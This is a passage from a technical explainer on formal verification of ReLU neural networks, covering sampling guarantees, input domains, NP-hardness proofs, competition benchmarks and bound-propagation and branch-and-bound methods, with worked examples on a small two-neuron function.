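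To find the number of samples needed, suppose that less than a fraction R of a box's volume gives outputs in Y. The probability that n random samples all succeed is then less than Rⁿ. To keep this below δ, we need:

n ≥ ln δ / ln R

With the paper's settings, R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, this is 1,379 samples per box. The guarantee applies to each box separately. If a run tests 1,024 boxes and we want 99.9 per cent confidence in all of them together, a standard correction doubles the number to 2,761 per box. The method skips the new samples if a box already contains enough successes from the training data, which is a weakness because the method selected the box for those successes.

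A box can pass this test and still contain failures. If the whole domain [−1, 1] is one box and the property is that g is positive, there is about an 18 per cent chance that all 1,379 samples miss the dip. RF-ProVe would then mark every input as safe, including x = −0.755. This result would still meet the method's requirement, because the property holds on 99.875 per cent of the box and the method requires only 99.5 per cent.

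In return, RF-ProVe is fast. Marzari and colleagues compared it with PREMAP and with an exact method on a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks called VCAS, and with PREMAP on Dubinsrejoin, a simulated aerospace control task:

| Task | Method | Regions | Share of preimage covered | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
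| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

The error is the share of the returned volume where the output is outside Y. The new samples do much to reduce the error, which was 3.4 per cent on Dubinsrejoin without them. PREMAP missed the 90 per cent coverage target on that task, but of the two methods, only PREMAP returns regions that contain no errors.

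The coverage figures for RF-ProVe are also estimates from samples. The paper proves a lower limit on coverage, but the experiments used 20,000 training samples, fewer than the theorem requires. At the settings used, it requires more than 44,000 for a network with a single input, and each additional input multiplies that minimum by 32.

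## From one input to thousands of inputs

A query about an image network has the same logic as the query about f on [−1, 1], because the definition of the problem, the margin, the rules for proof and refutation, and the meanings of SAT and UNSAT do not depend on how many numbers x contains. The VNN-LIB file gets longer, since a box around an image of 784 pixels takes 1,568 assertions instead of two.

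The domain is usually an interval when a network has one input, but with several inputs it can be a box, a ball, a polytope (a region with flat sides) or the set of images that another network can produce. The number of linear pieces can also grow enormously.

### Balls, boxes and weighted sums

For local robustness, the domain is usually a ball, the set of all inputs within a distance ε of a given input x₀. *Learn NNV in 3 Minutes* lists three common ways to measure that distance, and each gives the ball a different shape. The table also shows how far a weighted sum of the inputs can fall below its value at x₀.

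| Ball | What must be at most ε | Shape with two inputs | Largest fall in a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | The largest change in any input | Square | ε × the sum of the weights |
| ℓ2 | The square root of the sum of squared changes | Disc | ε × the square root of the sum of squared weights |
| ℓ1 | The sum of all the changes | Diamond | ε × the largest weight |

Changes and weights here are absolute values. In all three cases, the exact minimum over the ball is the value at x₀ minus the fall in the last column. In the ℓ∞ ball, each input can move by up to ε independently, so the worst case moves each one by ε in the direction that lowers the sum. In the ℓ2 ball, the sum falls fastest in the direction opposite the weight vector. In the ℓ1 ball, the changes can total at most ε, and the worst case applies the whole change to the input with the largest weight.

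Suppose 784 inputs each have a weight of 0.1, and the radius is 0.1. The weighted sum can move by 784 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.84 in the ℓ∞ ball, by 0.1 × √(784 × 0.01) = 0.28 in the ℓ2 ball, and by 0.01 in the ℓ1 ball. With one input, all three balls are the same interval, and the sum can move by 0.01.

The ℓ∞ result helps explain how an invisible change to an image can alter its classification. Hundreds of tiny changes add up if they all push the same way, but random changes mostly cancel. If each of the 784 inputs moves by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, the sum typically moves by about 0.16. Even among a million random samples, the largest movement is likely to be about 0.8, a tenth of the true worst case.

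The size of a ball therefore depends on its norm (the way of measuring distance) as well as its radius. The corners of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 are 2.8 away from the centre in the ℓ2 norm, so an ℓ2 ball needs a radius of 2.8 to contain them. A proof for the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.1 leaves almost all of the ℓ∞ ball of the same radius unchecked.

Many domains are boxes with unequal sides, like the ranges of distance and speed in the aircraft queries. The minimum of a weighted sum over such a box is just as easy to find, by setting inputs with positive weights to their lowest values and inputs with negative weights to their highest. In a general polytope the inputs can constrain each other, so finding the minimum requires solving a linear program. The ℓ∞ and ℓ1 balls are polytopes too, but the ℓ2 ball has a curved boundary, which linear inequalities can only approximate.

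### Counting points, corners and pieces

Five evenly spaced points and a slope limit were enough to prove that f is positive on [−1, 1]. A grid with five values for each of n inputs has 5ⁿ points. That is 3,125 points for an aircraft network with five inputs and about 10^548 for an image of 784 pixels.

Five values per input may also be too few. If a function can have a slope of 2 in each of five inputs, moving all five by one unit can change its output by 10. The grid then needs 15 values per input, or 759,375 points, to guarantee a positive result when the true minimum is 0.75. A good slope limit is also hard to calculate. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) note in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that, for networks with two hidden layers, even approximating the smallest valid limit within a constant factor is NP-hard.

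Checking only the corners of the box is impractical, because a box with 784 inputs has 2^784 corners, or about 10^236. It is also unreliable, because a function's minimum is sure to lie at a corner only in special cases, such as when the function is linear. For example, g is positive at both ends of [−1, 1] but negative at −0.755.

It is better to count the linear pieces. Each ReLU in the first hidden layer switches state along a flat boundary, which is a point for one input, a line for two, and a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent for more. Three lines cut a flat surface into at most seven regions, one fewer than the eight patterns of three ReLUs. In general, the number of regions that m boundaries produce in d dimensions grows no faster than m^d and never exceeds 2^m (*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, 2024).

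The aircraft networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each. The first layer can divide the input space into at most 2,369,936 regions, which is the number of ways to choose at most five of its 50 boundaries, compared with about 10^15 patterns. Each later layer can divide every existing region into at most that many parts, so six layers can produce at most about 2 × 10^38 regions. This is far below the 2 × 10^90 patterns but still too many to list.

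Froese and colleagues base an algorithm on this count. It cuts the domain into regions layer by layer, as ExactLine does with a line, then solves linear programs in each region to check the property. For a network with n ReLUs per layer, h hidden layers and d varying inputs, the running time grows roughly as n^(hd), which is exponential in both depth and the number of varying inputs.

These are upper limits, and a network with many inputs can have very few linear pieces. Suppose a network averages 784 inputs, each between −1 and 1, and applies f to the average. The average also lies between −1 and 1, so the smallest output is still 0.75. The network has three linear pieces, separated by two parallel boundaries, so solving three linear programs proves that its output is positive over this domain. The grid for the same domain would have 10^548 points.

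A network without ReLUs has only one linear piece. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that standard verification questions about such networks reduce to linear programs, which computers can solve in polynomial time, or time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This holds for any number of inputs as long as the weights are fixed. If the weights can vary too, the problem becomes hard because the output contains products of unknown numbers.

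### A million pieces from one input

Depth can produce a huge number of pieces from a single input. Consider this function on [0, 1]:

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2)

The function t rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 over the second. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, t(x) covers the whole interval from 0 to 1, so t(t(x)) traces a complete tent. It traces another as x goes from 1/2 to 1. Applying t to its own output therefore doubles the number of linear pieces from two to four, and each further application doubles it again.

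Applying t 20 times takes 20 hidden layers of two neurons each. This network has 40 hidden neurons and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 linear pieces, whereas a single hidden layer with 40 neurons could produce at most 41. Its output is exactly zero at 524,289 evenly spaced points, including both ends of the interval, but rises to 1 between every two neighbouring points, so sampling only those points would miss every nonzero output.

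However, a property can be easy to prove even when the network has a million pieces. To prove that the output never exceeds 1, we can use the fact that t maps every number between 0 and 1 to a number between 0 and 1. Applying this fact to each of the 20 layers completes the proof without examining any individual piece. To show that verification is hard, we need a network that has no such shortcut.

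### Logical formulas as networks

We can build such networks from logical formulas. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. The solver's answer "SAT" is named after this problem. In the standard form, the formula is a list of clauses joined by "and", and each clause is a list of variables or their negations joined by "or". A formula with v variables has 2ᵛ possible assignments, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula.

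The SAT ReLU benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* translates formulas of this kind into verification queries. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs, and two outputs, y₁ and y₂. Each input ranges from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The query is satisfied by an input at which y₁ is at least 1, meaning that every clause holds, and y₂ is at most 0, meaning that every input is exactly 0 or 1.

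One choice of weights that fits this layout uses a single ReLU to detect the failure of each clause. For "a or b", the ReLU is ReLU(1 − a − b). It equals 1 if both variables are 0, and 0 if either is 1. For a negated variable, replace a with 1 − a. Then:

y₁ = 1 − (the sum of the clause ReLUs)

The remaining 2v ReLUs penalise inputs between 0 and 1. Each variable a contributes ReLU(a) − 2 ReLU(a − 1/2) to y₂. This equals t(a)/2, where t is the tent function above, so it is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between.

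The four clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b" show why the penalty is necessary. Every assignment violates exactly one of them, so the formula is unsatisfiable. At each of the four corners of the domain, one clause ReLU equals 1 and y₁ is 0. But at a = b = 0.5, all four clause ReLUs equal 0 and y₁ is 1, as if the formula were true. The second output excludes this point because y₂ is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 there, so the right answer to the query is UNSAT.

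Verification is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every verification query would also give a fast way to decide whether any logical formula can be satisfied. An NP-hard problem is NP-complete if it is also in NP, meaning that every "yes" answer (here, that a counterexample exists) has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) notes that the certificate can be the state of each ReLU, because a linear program can find the counterexample once those states are fixed.

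There is no known certificate of this kind for showing that no counterexample exists. Most complexity theorists believe that some true properties have no short proof. This is one reason a verifier's SAT answers are much easier to check than its UNSAT answers.

The original proof of NP-completeness, by Katz and colleagues, contained flaws. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired them and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. It also remains NP-hard for networks whose weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number.

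NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and a realistic network might not resemble an encoded formula. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that adding a little random noise to the weights would not make the hard cases easy, so their difficulty does not depend on unrealistically precise weights. But this does not show that the networks people train are hard to verify.

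The SAT ReLU benchmark can also expose false proofs, as SoundnessBench does, because its creator knows the right answers in advance. It contains 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, each with 2 to 100 variables.

### Hard queries with a single input

Verification can be hard even when a network has few inputs. The encoding above uses one input per variable, but a single number can hold the values of many variables in its binary digits. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, which can stand for "true, false, true".

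A network can read these digits one at a time, and the running example turns out to be the right tool. Without its constant, f is a step with a sloping edge: f(x) − 0.75 is 0 when x is at most −0.5, and 1 when x is at least 0. For a number x between 0 and 7, the first binary digit is therefore:

f(x − 4) − 0.75

For x = 5, the first digit is 1. Subtracting 4 leaves a remainder of 1, so the same step placed at 2 gives 0 for the second digit. The remainder stays at 1, and the step placed at 1 gives 1 for the third. Each digit takes one more hidden layer. The digits then go into a network like the one for SAT ReLU, and one extra ReLU can merge its two outputs into a single margin. The resulting network has one input and one output, and it has a counterexample exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

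Each digit is 0 or 1 when x is a whole number, but the domain also contains the numbers in between. At x = 3.75, the three digits are all 0.5. The penalty for values between 0 and 1 rejects this input, as it rejected a = b = 0.5 before. A penalty like this is necessary because a ReLU network is continuous, so its digits cannot jump from 0 to 1.

Bassan and colleagues use binary digits to argue that verification is NP-hard for networks with one input and one output. Their construction, as written, has a gap because it claims to convert every number in an interval into exact zeros and ones. Froese and colleagues prove the result without this gap. They use digits in a larger base, each identifying one true variable, and the second half of their network gives no false positives for fractional digits.

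This result is consistent with the easy one-dimensional method from earlier. With a fixed number of layers, the number of segments on a line grows only polynomially with the network's width, so listing them is feasible. The hard networks get deeper as the formula gets longer. Their inputs must also be very precise. A formula with 100 variables requires whole numbers up to about 10^30, while a standard 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and a computer could run a small network on all of them. One-input queries are therefore hard mainly in exact arithmetic.

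### Hardness by number of inputs

Shallow networks with several inputs are a more practical case. Ideally, adding an input would multiply the running time by a factor that doesn't depend on the network's width. For example, a running time of 2^d × n³, where d is the number of inputs and n is the width, would be manageable for ten inputs, even for wide networks. Listing the pieces of a network with one hidden layer takes about n^d steps, so with ten inputs, doubling the width makes it about a thousand times slower.

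Froese and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, the ideal algorithm does not exist. Their proof starts from the problem of choosing one person from each of k groups so that everyone chosen knows everyone else. The obvious method tries every combination, and researchers believe that any method's running time must have an exponent that grows with k.

The puzzle becomes a network with k inputs and one hidden layer. Suppose that there are three groups of two, and that the people have the numbers 1 and 2, 4 and 8, and 13 and 21. Each input selects a person from one group. The network adds up narrow tents of height 1, similar to the one that made g negative:

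- Each input has a tent at the number of each person in its group.
- Each pair of inputs has a tent wherever their sum matches two people who know each other. If 1 knows 8, for example, there is a tent where the first two inputs add up to 9.

No two pairs of the chosen numbers have the same sum, so a sum of 9 can only come from 1 and 8. If the puzzle has a solution, all three people and all three pairs contribute 1, and the output reaches 6. If it has none, at least one of these contributions is always missing, and the output never exceeds 5. Proving that the output stays below 6 is therefore as hard as proving that the puzzle has no solution.

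The number of inputs equals the number of groups, so a fast algorithm for networks with few inputs would also solve the puzzle quickly when there are few groups. Froese and colleagues conclude that listing the linear pieces is essentially the best possible method in the worst case. Their conclusion depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproved but widely used assumption that satisfiability takes exponential time. Other methods can still do much better on typical networks, as the verifiers in the next section do.

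### How benchmarks choose their domains

A pixel ball is the simplest domain for an image network. In the competition, some pixel-ball queries for VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, let only one pixel change, while others let all 150,528 input values change. These domains stay close to one image. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports that when the domain contained every possible image, verification always produced counterexamples, but they were images that no camera would record on a road, such as pictures without texture.

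Cheng and colleagues wanted to check that a driving network from Audi never steers far to the left when the road bends to the right. Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as inequalities on pixels, so they trained a small classifier to recognise it from the values in one of the network's last layers. Their domain was a polytope of values in that layer, bounded by the smallest and largest values of each neuron on the training data and, in some cases, of the difference between neighbouring neurons. They proved the property for this domain, assuming that the classifier is always right. New images could produce values outside the polytope, so the proof also needs a monitor that warns when this happens.

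Text is harder to perturb than images because a word, unlike a pixel value, cannot be changed by 0.1. The safeNLP benchmark uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a sentence. Its networks classify sentences, either to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine or to identify medical queries. Each sentence of the relevant class has variants with the same meaning, made by changing characters and words or rephrasing the sentence. The domain is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the variants, and the classifier must give every point in it the right class.

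Each box has 30 dimensions, and each network has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. Such a network is small by modern standards, but the region-counting formula gives an upper limit of about 2 × 10^29 linear pieces. Choosing the size and shape of the box is also difficult. *NLP Verification* (2024) found that very small regions contain almost no sentence embeddings, so a proof about one covers hardly any real sentences. Larger boxes can include sentences with a different meaning. *ANTONIO* (2023), a tool for building such domains, groups similar sentences and rotates the boxes to fit them more closely.

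A network can also generate the domain. In the distribution-shift benchmark, a generator takes an image of a handwritten digit and a short list of numbers that controls how much to slant it, and a classifier labels the result. The images that the generator can produce form a curved set with no simple description, so the benchmark joins the generator and classifier into one network. The domain is then a ball around a typical setting of the control numbers.

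*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) introduced this approach and measured how large a ball each verifier could prove safe in tests on slanted digits and photographs with added fog. The generator makes the query harder by adding layers, some with curved activation functions. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) contrasts the resulting proofs with an earlier method that gives only probabilistic guarantees for the same kind of shift.

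In the MetaRoom benchmark, a robot's camera moves slightly forwards or backwards, or turns slightly to the side. Only one number varies, either the distance or the angle, so the possible images form a curve through a space of 5,376 pixel values. The benchmark replaces this curve with a box bounded by the lowest and highest value of each pixel along it.

The box contains every image on the curve, so a proof for the box also holds for the camera. But the box ignores how pixels change together. Suppose one pixel brightens by up to 0.1 while another darkens by the same amount. Their sum is constant on the curve, but in the box it can rise or fall by up to 0.1. A counterexample in the box may therefore be an image that no camera position produces. This looseness may be one reason the movements are so small, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree.

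Cersyve uses the largest domains relative to the range of possible inputs. Its networks are safety certificates for control systems, such as vehicles or robots. A certificate assigns a number to every state of the system, and the states with a number of zero or less form a region that should be safe. Verification must show that every state in the region satisfies the safety constraint and that the controller never takes the system out of the region. The region can be anywhere in the bounded state space, so the domain is that whole space.

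These networks have only two to six inputs, but Yang, Hu and colleagues found that verifying a fairly small one with four inputs could take more than two hours (*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, 2024). They used mixed integer programming, which they considered better suited to such small networks than more advanced verifiers. They argue that the task is in some ways harder than checking image robustness, which covers only a small ball around one image and leaves out most of the input space. To speed up verification, they trained the networks to have fewer linear pieces by penalising differences between the activation patterns of neighbouring states.

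### Inputs that vary

The number of inputs in the network file can overstate the size of the domain, because some inputs may be fixed. A fixed input contributes a constant to each first-layer neuron, and we can add that constant to the neuron's bias. This gives an equivalent network with only the inputs that vary. In the example with 784 weights of 0.1, letting only one pixel change by 0.1 moves the sum by 0.01, the same as with one input.

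| Benchmark | Inputs listed | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 150,528 | 1 to 150,528 |
| MetaRoom | 5,376 | One camera movement, replaced by a box of up to 5,376 pixel values |
| Distribution shift | 792 | Probably 8 |
| Collins RUL (robustness queries) | 400 to 800 | 2 to 16 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 30 |
| Cersyve | 2 to 6 | All |

The competition report lists 792 "effective" inputs for distribution shift. These are most likely the 784 pixels of the original image, which stay fixed, plus eight control numbers.

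The same simplification works when many inputs change together in a fixed proportion. If a lamp brightens every pixel of an image x₀ by the same amount s, then s can replace all 784 pixels as the only input, and a new first layer computes the pixels exactly from s. This method does not directly apply to MetaRoom because its pixels do not change in proportion to the camera's movement.

Even the number of inputs that vary doesn't determine how hard a query is. The domain of a single-pixel query on VGGNet16 is only a line segment, but the segment still passes through a very large network. A query in which every pixel varies can be easy if the changes are too small to switch many ReLUs. Cersyve has few inputs but a wide domain, so many ReLUs can change state, and a checker has to account for those changes.

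## How a checker decides by bounding and splitting

A checker usually starts by searching for a counterexample, because finding one settles the query with the least computation. If it finds none, it computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole domain. If the bound is not positive, it splits the query into smaller ones and bounds each. For f on [−1, 1], we can do all of this by hand.

### Searching for a counterexample

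The standard search is projected gradient descent. It starts at a random point, computes the slope of the margin with respect to each input, moves each input slightly in the direction that lowers the margin, and moves any input that has left the domain back to the nearest edge. It repeats these steps many times, usually from several starting points. Each step takes little more computation than running the network, and one failing input disproves the property, so searching first can save the checker a long attempt to prove something false. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that the basic tool SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples this way. The winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182 with all its methods, on a larger set of benchmarks. A failed search doesn't prove that the property holds, because the search can miss a dip like the one in g.

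### Interval bounds

The simplest bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, working forward from the input. When x lies in [−1, 1], the first hidden neuron's weighted sum, 2x + 1, lies in [−1, 3], so its output lies in [0, 3]. The second neuron's sum, 2x, lies in [−2, 2], so its output lies in [0, 2]. The lowest network output these ranges allow is 0 − 2 + 0.75 = −1.25, and the highest is 3 − 0 + 0.75 = 3.75. The result is inconclusive because this interval contains both positive and negative numbers.

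The calculation is correct but ignores that both neurons depend on the same x. The first neuron outputs 0 only when x is at most −0.5, and the second outputs 2 only when x is 1. No input does both, but the checker can't exclude the combination once it has replaced x with a separate range for each neuron.

Splitting the domain restores part of the dependency, because two neurons that read the same short interval cannot be far out of step:

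| Piece | ReLU(2x + 1) | ReLU(2x) | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 | 0.75 |

All three lower bounds are positive, so f is positive on [−1, 1]. Splitting only at zero would not have proved this, because the lower bound on [0, 1] is 1 − 2 + 0.75 = −0.25.

With many inputs, it is convenient to store each range as a centre c and a radius r. If a layer has weights W and biases b, its weighted sums have:

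centre = Wc + b

radius = |W|r

Here |W| is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The checker then applies the ReLU to both ends of each range and moves on to the next layer. The whole process takes about as much arithmetic as running the network twice.

The bounds are loose because the radius formula uses the absolute values of the weights, so errors add up even where the real values would cancel. If each neuron takes input from 50 others with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, one layer can multiply the radius by 5, and six such layers can multiply it by up to 15,625.

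### Linear bounds and their slopes

A checker can keep the dependency on x by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Suppose that a ReLU's weighted sum z lies between l and u. If l is at least zero, the output is z, and if u is at most zero, the output is 0, so no approximation is necessary. A ReLU with l below zero and u above it is unstable, and its output satisfies:

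αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the origin and is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1.

Both neurons of f are unstable on [−1, 1]. To bound f from below, we need a line below the first neuron, which f adds, and a line above the second, which f subtracts. With slope a, the first line is a(2x + 1). The second is 2(2x + 2)/4 = x + 1. Therefore:

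f(x) ≥ a(2x + 1) − (x + 1) + 0.75 = (2a − 1)x + a − 0.25

This bound is itself a straight line, so its minimum is at one end of the domain:

| Slope a | Lower bound on f(x) | Minimum on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −x − 0.25 | −1.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | x + 0.75 | −0.25 |

Slope 1/2 proves the property without any splitting. In fact, any slope strictly between 5/12 and 3/4 would do.

CROWN, a method from 2018, applies this idea to networks with many layers and inputs:

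1. Find limits l and u for the weighted sum of every hidden neuron.
2. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Replace each output with its lower line if its weight is positive and with its upper line if its weight is negative.
3. Each line is a function of a weighted sum of the layer before, so substitute those sums. Repeat the last two steps until only the inputs remain.
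4. Minimise the resulting linear function over the domain.

For a box or a ball, the last step uses the formulas from the previous section. The first step takes the most computation, because the checker finds the limits for each hidden neuron by treating that neuron as the output and working back to the input. With L layers of n neurons, this takes on the order of L²n³ multiplications, compared with Ln² for intervals. For one of the aircraft networks, that means roughly four million multiplications instead of 26,000. Graphics processors do this kind of arithmetic well, which is much of the reason for the method's success.

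CROWN usually sets the lower slope to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise, which keeps the area between the two lines small. The first neuron of f has limits −1 and 3, so its slope is 1, and the resulting bound of −0.25 does not prove the property. This rule treats each neuron separately, but the best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses that neuron's output.

α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable and improves them by gradient ascent, the same kind of calculation that trains networks. Between slopes 1/2 and 1, the guaranteed minimum of f is 0.75 − a, so lowering a raises it. With steps of 0.25, the slope moves from 1 to 0.75, where the bound is 0, and then to 0.5, where it is 0.25. Every slope along the way gives a valid bound, so the checker can stop early without risking a false proof. In a deep network, each hidden neuron's limits could have their own set of slopes.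 To keep the number manageable, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, share one set among all the neurons of a layer.

### Bounds on several neurons together

Even with the best slope, the lower bound on f is only 0.25, while the true minimum is 0.75. The lines cause this gap. At x = −0.5, the upper line allows the second neuron to output 0.5, although its real output there is 0.

A linear program would also return 0.25 for f. Older verifiers gave a general-purpose solver all three edges of the triangle that encloses an unstable ReLU's graph, namely ReLU(z) ≥ 0, ReLU(z) ≥ z and the upper line. Wang and colleagues prove that optimised slopes always reach the linear program's answer if the limits on the hidden neurons are the same. The limits on f's hidden neurons are already exact, so they cannot be tightened to improve the result. Researchers call this restriction the convex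 relaxation barrier, and it applies to any method that encloses each ReLU separately in the tightest possible convex shape.

To get past it, a checker needs a fact about several neurons at once. Let h₁ and h₂ be the outputs of the two neurons. If the checker can show that h₁ ≥ h₂, then f(x) ≥ 0.75 follows. We can prove h₁ ≥ h₂ by considering which neurons are active. If neither is active, h₁ − h₂ is 0. If only the first is active, the difference is h₁, which is not negative. If both are active, the difference is 1. The second cannot be active alone, so h₁ − h₂ ≥ 0 for every input in the domain.

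Multi-neuron relaxations add inequalities of this sort, but computing them for every group of neurons takes too long. Shmuel and Katz therefore select only the two or three neurons in one layer that a splitting rule ranks as most promising. They bound combinations of these neurons in each pattern of states and keep the weakest bound, as above. They added this method to Marabou and tested it on 344 robustness queries about small image classifiers. The new version solved 301, compared with 202 for the standard version. A version that treated nearly all neurons this way solved only 94, because it spent most of its time computing bounds.

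The average time per solved query also fell, from 751 to 619 seconds, but each average covers only the queries which that version solved, so the two cover different sets. Nearly two thirds of the extra solutions came from a single network, on which the number of solved queries rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. The standard version was faster on many easy queries.

Another approach keeps track of products of neuron values. Let s₁ = h₁ − (2x + 1) and s₂ = h₂ − 2x be the amounts by which the ReLUs raise their inputs. These are never negative, and either h or s is always zero for each neuron, so h₁s₁ = 0 and h₂s₂ = 0. Subtracting the two definitions gives:

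h₁ − s₁ − h₂ + s₂ = 1

Multiply this equation by h₁, then separately by h₂, and subtract the second result from the first:

h₁ − h₂ = (h₁ − h₂)² + h₁s₂ + h₂s₁

Nothing on the right can be negative, so h₁ is at least h₂, and f is at least 0.75.

A doubly non-negative relaxation automates arguments like this one. It treats every product of two values as a new unknown and requires the square of any weighted sum to be non-negative, along with every product of two non-negative values. The older semidefinite relaxations impose the constraints on squares but not all of those on products, and the proof above needs both kinds.

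Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) tested this relaxation in *(DNN)²* on 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, and it matched the exact minimum in 95 per cent of queries. Larger networks are harder to handle because the number of products grows with the square of the number of neurons. A standard solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. Their compressed form avoids this problem and is much faster to solve, but its solution is a valid bound only after a further check, which still uses the slow kind of solver. Nobody yet knows whether the relaxation stays this accurate on large, trained networks.

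Semidefinite methods have had more practical success with ℓ2 balls. α-CROWN builds its lines from a separate range for each neuron, so the lines must be valid throughout a box. With many inputs, as the previous section showed, the corners of that box lie far outside the ℓ2 ball. f has the same problem on a small scale. As x varies, the pair (2x + 1, 2x) moves along a line segment, but the box around that segment contains the point (−1, 2), where h₁ − h₂ would be −2.

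SDP-CROWN, from 2025, restricts the box with an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the neurons. A layer's weights usually tilt the ellipsoid, and enclosing the tilted shape in an upright one can add a lot of empty space. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version that keeps the tilted shape. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the checker proves robustness. On five networks trained without limits on their slopes, the new version raised verified accuracy by 17 to 57.5 percentage points over the best earlier method. On one digit classifier it rose from 33 to 90.5 per cent, while α-CROWN alone verified no images. The new version took longer on most networks, for example 21 seconds per image instead of 7 on one photograph classifier.

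### Exact encodings

A checker can remove the approximation, rather than tighten it, by considering each unstable neuron's two states separately. For f this gives four cases. One is impossible, and the other three are the segments from the one-dimensional example. Integer and logical encodings both leave an existing solver to organise these cases.

The integer encoding gives each unstable neuron a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. If z is the weighted sum, with limits l and u, and h is the output, the constraints are:

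h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

When δ is 1, these constraints force h to equal z, and when δ is 0, they force h to be zero. For the first neuron of f, the last two constraints are h₁ ≤ 3δ₁ and h₁ ≤ 2x + 1 + (1 − δ₁). A mixed integer solver, like the kind Tjeng and Tedrake used in 2017, can then minimise h₁ − h₂ + 0.75 and return the exact minimum, 0.75.

Such a solver begins by letting each δ take any value between 0 and 1. That turns the constraints back into the triangle, so the solver's first bound for f is 0.25. It then fixes one δ at a time until the remaining gap closes. Tight limits l and u make the triangle smaller and reduce the number of cases. For small digit classifiers, Wang and colleagues found it worthwhile to spend 80 per cent of the time budget improving some of these limits with integer programming before splitting. In 2026, α,β-CROWN still used integer programming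 for the smaller networks it checked.

The logical encoding describes each ReLU as a choice: either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0. One part of the solver makes the choices, and another checks whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution. Reluplex and Marabou work this way. If the solver chooses "first inactive, second active" for f, the constraints require x to be at most −0.5 and at least 0. A solver with conflict-driven clause learning, such as NeuralSAT, turns this contradiction into a rule that the first neuron must be active whenever the second is. In a larger network with these two neurons, the rule would eliminate a quarter of all activation patterns.

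### Branch and bound

Most current verifiers combine case splitting with fast bounds. In branch and bound, the checker keeps a list of unsettled subproblems, starting with only the original query. It takes a subproblem from the list, computes a lower bound on the margin, and discards the subproblem if the bound is positive. Otherwise it splits the subproblem in two and puts both parts on the list. The property holds if the list becomes empty.

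The linear bound also gives a candidate counterexample with almost no extra computation. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, take the input where the bound is lowest, which for a box is always a corner, and run the real network on it. If the property fails there, the counterexample is real and the checker can stop. With slope 1, the bound on f is lowest at x = −1, but f(−1) is 0.75, so the candidate is not a real counterexample and the checker has to split.

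For a case that needs splitting even with the best slope, take the stricter property that f(x) is above 0.5. It is true, but the bound of 0.25 does not prove it. Suppose that the checker splits on the sign of the first neuron's sum, 2x + 1. In the inactive case, h₁ is exactly 0, and with the old upper line for the second neuron:

f(x) ≥ −(x + 1) + 0.75 = −x − 0.25

The minimum of this over the whole domain is −1.25, which is worse than before the split, because the calculation used h₁ = 0 but not the condition that comes with it, 2x + 1 ≤ 0. With one input, we could shorten the interval to [−1, −0.5]. With many inputs, the condition is a slanted cut through the box, and the formula for minimising over a box cannot account for it.

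β-CROWN, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, moves the condition into the bound. Since 2x + 1 is never positive in this case, adding β(2x + 1) for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the right-hand side, so the bound stays valid:

f(x) ≥ −x − 0.25 + β(2x + 1)

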